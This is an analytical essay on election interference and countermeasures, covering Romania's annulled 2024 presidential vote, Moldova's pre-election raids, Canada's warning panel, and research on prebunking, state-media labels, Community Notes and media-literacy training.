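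Nor has anyone shown how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu received about 2.12 million, some 351,000 more than Ciolacu, who came third. Suppose that the people won over by illegal promotion would otherwise have stayed at home. To put Georgescu in the second round, they would have had to make up at least this share of his voters:

351,000 ÷ 2,120,000 ≈ 17%

That is possible for a candidate few people knew a month earlier. But many Romanians were angry with the governing parties, and the polls may have missed some of his support.

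#### The Venice Commission's standards

In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published standards for cancelling elections. Under these standards, a court should cancel an election only as a last resort, when violations may have affected the result. It should give reasons that the public can check, and it shouldn't rely solely on classified intelligence. The commission added that violations are particularly hard to prove in online campaigns.

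The president of Romania's Constitutional Court, Simina Tănăsescu, defended the annulment in an April 2026 interview covered by Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). She cited violations of voters' rights and of candidates' right to be elected, and blatant disregard of campaign finance rules. She also said the Venice Commission had backed these reasons, which overstates its position, because it had declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case. The court met the commission's standards poorly, since it acted on its own initiative, four days after confirming the result, and the public could read only summaries of the intelligence.

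Still, none of Tănăsescu's reasons depends on a foreign culprit. Secret funding breaks Romanian law whether it comes from Moscow or Bucharest.

#### The rerun and the later inquiries

The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won about 41% in the first round, far more than Georgescu had in the cancelled election, so the cancellation had not made nationalist candidates less popular. Simion lost the runoff in May 2025 to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, who won about 54% of the vote. Simion also alleged foreign interference, but the court unanimously rejected his challenge, according to JURIST's *Romania court rejects attempt to overturn election results* (2025).

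Ten months after the first election, Dan still had no "clear picture" of what had happened, according to Romania Insider's *President says not much clarity on Romania's cancelled presidential elections yet* (2025). The prosecutor general then announced that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia that had targeted Romanians during the campaign, using nostalgia, conspiracy theories, religion and alternative medicine, themes in use since 2022 (Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*). Dan called this solid proof and estimated that Georgescu had benefited from €20 million in undeclared money. According to Dumitrescu's *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*, he also acknowledged that the authorities had not previously had proof of Russian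 interference through advertising, so some of the best evidence against Russia seems to have emerged long after the court ruled.

Dan had promised voters a full report on the annulment. According to Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*, he first expected it by the end of January 2026, but it was still unpublished in late November. On 27 November he said that Russian influence was not the legal ground for the annulment, and that a TikTok report of 27,000 coordinated accounts had since confirmed the court's suspicions. Coordinated accounts are not necessarily Russian. On 3 December he said his report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu's *Nicușor Dan* (2026)).

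The delay has left room for rival accounts. AUR published its own report of more than 430 pages on 23 November (Antipa, 2026, *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Prosecutors have received 600 complaints about the annulment itself and opened a criminal file, which so far covers the events and names no suspect (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

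The Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives disputed the Russian role in a report and accused the EU of interfering instead (Dumitrescu, in *US House of Representatives*). It cited TikTok's statement that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. Dan replied that the document reflected only part of one company's response (Năstase, 2026, in *Nicusor Dan*). TikTok's statement is hard to reconcile with the 27,000 accounts Dan cites, unless the two figures describe different networks. Outsiders don't have the data to check.

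#### The EU's case against TikTok

The European Commission could settle some of this. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data relevant to elections between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025 (European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*). On 17 December it opened a case under the Digital Services Act. The case covers whether TikTok limited the manipulation of its recommendations and how it handled political advertising (SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024).

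In October 2026 the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, DailyBusiness.ro reports, and was also examining platforms' conduct in other European elections. TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on the European Democracy Shield, urged the Commission to publish its findings on platforms (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026)). In November the EU accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, but in a separate matter, the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations. Two years after the election, Romanians still have no official finding on whether TikTok's recommendations gave Georgescu an unfair advantage.

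### Moldova acts before the vote

Moldova has about 2.4 million people, yet in 2025 the EEAS recorded more incidents against it than against any country except Ukraine and France. Much of the Russian effort there also involved cash. Moldovan police said that a network led by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman in Moscow, had sent about $39 million to 138,000 people, or about $280 each, around the 2024 presidential election and referendum on joining the EU.

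Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the authorities fined people for selling their votes. Six days before the vote, police carried out about 250 raids and detained 74 people over an alleged plot to cause unrest. A BBC reporter exposed part of the online campaign by joining a network that offered about $170 a month for posting pro-Russian videos. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts whose videos had 23 million views.

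The governing pro-European party kept its majority, though that doesn't prove the police action worked. Payments are at least easier to investigate than persuasion, because they leave records and recipients can testify.

Acting early has its own risks, because a government facing a real threat can still use that threat to disadvantage its opponents. Moldova's electoral commission excluded two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign, and international observers said this limited the parties' right to an effective remedy. Moldova also opened only two polling stations in Russia, where many Moldovans live.

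### Canada's warning panel

Since 2019, Canada has left the decision on whether to warn voters to five senior civil servants: the head of the civil service, the national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. They receive intelligence briefings during a campaign. If they agree that an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, they inform the party leaders and the public. Ministers don't make the decision, because they are usually candidates.

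The panel has never issued such a warning. In 2021 false claims circulated in Chinese-language media about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative candidate near Vancouver who had proposed a register of foreign agents. He lost his seat. Officials could not establish that China had directed the claims, and the panel judged that the threshold had not been met nationally. A national threshold can leave voters in a single district without a useful warning.

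In the 2025 campaign, Canadian officials partly solved this problem by holding regular public briefings on lesser incidents. In April they described WeChat posts about the prime minister, Mark Carney, and linked the account behind them to a Chinese Communist Party body. They gave figures for the posts' audience and said the election remained free and fair. Voters could judge how serious the interference was, and the panel could keep its formal warning for an emergency.

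### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means teaching people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it, usually with a harmless example. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. They ran two as YouTube ads and, within a day, asked about 22,600 users to name the technique in an invented headline. People who had seen a video answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than those who hadn't. A view cost about 5 cents, so each extra correct answer cost about a dollar.

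Videos that teach voters to recognize manipulation tricks are cheap, but naming a trick in a quiz is easier than noticing it in a busy feed. The effect also fades. Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with more than 11,000 people and found that texts and videos could work for about a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner. Reminders helped the effect last. An election authority would therefore do best to run the videos in the last few weeks before the vote and repeat them.

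Explaining how officials protect the vote may also help. Carey and colleagues (2025) found that giving people these facts in advance increased their confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. This is particularly useful against rumours of fraud because they are easy to predict.

### Labels on state media

A label can identify an outlet as government-funded. Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed Americans election misinformation from RT and found that such a label could counteract the misinformation's effect, but only when the label was too prominent to miss.

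X removed its state-media labels in April 2023. NewsGuard found that engagement with a group of Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets rose by 70% over the next 90 days. But X also stopped limiting the reach of such accounts around the same time, so removing the labels may explain only part of the increase. Labels also don't help with covert channels, which far outnumber the open ones.

### Notes written by users

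X's Community Notes lets volunteers write corrections and rate one another's. The software shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, it models each rating as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only left-wing raters like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when raters on both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain their agreement. X has generally shown notes that score at least 0.4.

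Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts on X that received a Community Note with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Many useful notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. For 209 of them, X had not shown the notes to all users.

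Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for one side to take over a note-rating system, but it also slows the system down on the most divisive subjects, which influence operators prefer. Operators could also open accounts on both sides and use them to rate notes, as the Internet Research Agency might have done with its rival pages.

### Teaching media literacy

Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news. The share of Americans who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%, and a smaller effect remained several weeks later. The tips also helped well-educated Indians who took the survey online, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

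Longer courses can do more. In the Indian state of Bihar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2025) randomly assigned more than 13,000 teenagers to media-literacy classes or English lessons. The media-literacy students became better at telling true claims from false ones and were still better four months later. Their parents improved too. However, when Badrinathan had earlier tested an hour-long session with adults in the same state, it had no significant overall effect. Schools can use longer courses to prepare future voters, but the lessons take months, so they can't be organised once a campaign has begun.

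Learning to run bots may not help people spot them. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which teams from 18 Australian universities built AI bots to influence a simulated election. The bots wrote about 7 million posts, roughly 60% of the platform's content. Afterwards, the students were no more confident that they could detect bots. This is weak evidence against the method, because only 83 students answered the final survey, compared with 256 at the start, and there was no control group. The result also concerns students' confidence, not their skill, and after four weeks of making convincing bots they may have been right to stay unsure.

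### When warnings backfire

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones. Marking a headline "Rated false" reduced belief in it by about 13 percentage points without noticeably affecting belief in unmarked headlines.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) also found that fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could each increase doubt about true information, in tests on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people detect fakes, but did make them disbelieve real videos. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of prebunking games and concluded that players mostly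 became more likely to call any headline false.

Because most news is true, a warning can make voters reject more true stories than false ones, even if it reduces belief in false stories by a larger percentage. Suppose a voter sees 100 stories, 95 of them true, and a warning makes her reject an extra 10% of the false ones and 3% of the true ones. On average, she rejects half a false story and almost three true ones. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how harmful the false stories are, but rejecting true stories would serve a campaign meant to make voters believe nothing.

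### When to warn, and when to cancel

The evidence supports warning voters about something specific, such as a forged video or a false polling date, and saying how many people it has reached. Officials can do this without knowing who is responsible. They should name a country only if they have evidence for it, because a mistaken hint of foreign involvement can also mislead voters, as one about Hunter Biden's laptop did in 2020. If an operation has reached almost nobody, officials should usually leave any warning to platforms and researchers.

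Canada's panel is a better model than leaving the decision to ministers, but its members still work for the government of the day. A country with less trust in its civil service could include judges or people chosen by the opposition. Whoever decides should brief all the main parties during the campaign and afterwards publish their reasons for speaking out or staying silent.

Cancelling a vote requires much stronger evidence than issuing a warning. Officials can correct a mistaken warning the next day, but nobody can restore the more than nine million ballots that Romania's court threw out. Before cancelling a vote, a court should be able to show publicly that someone seriously broke the rules and that this could plausibly have changed who won or reached the second round. Foreign involvement alone isn't enough, since foreign operations often fail, and it isn't necessary if a domestic campaign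 was corrupt enough. Romania's court had reasonable evidence of rule-breaking but published little to show its effect on the result, so although the decision may have been right, voters had to take too much on trust.
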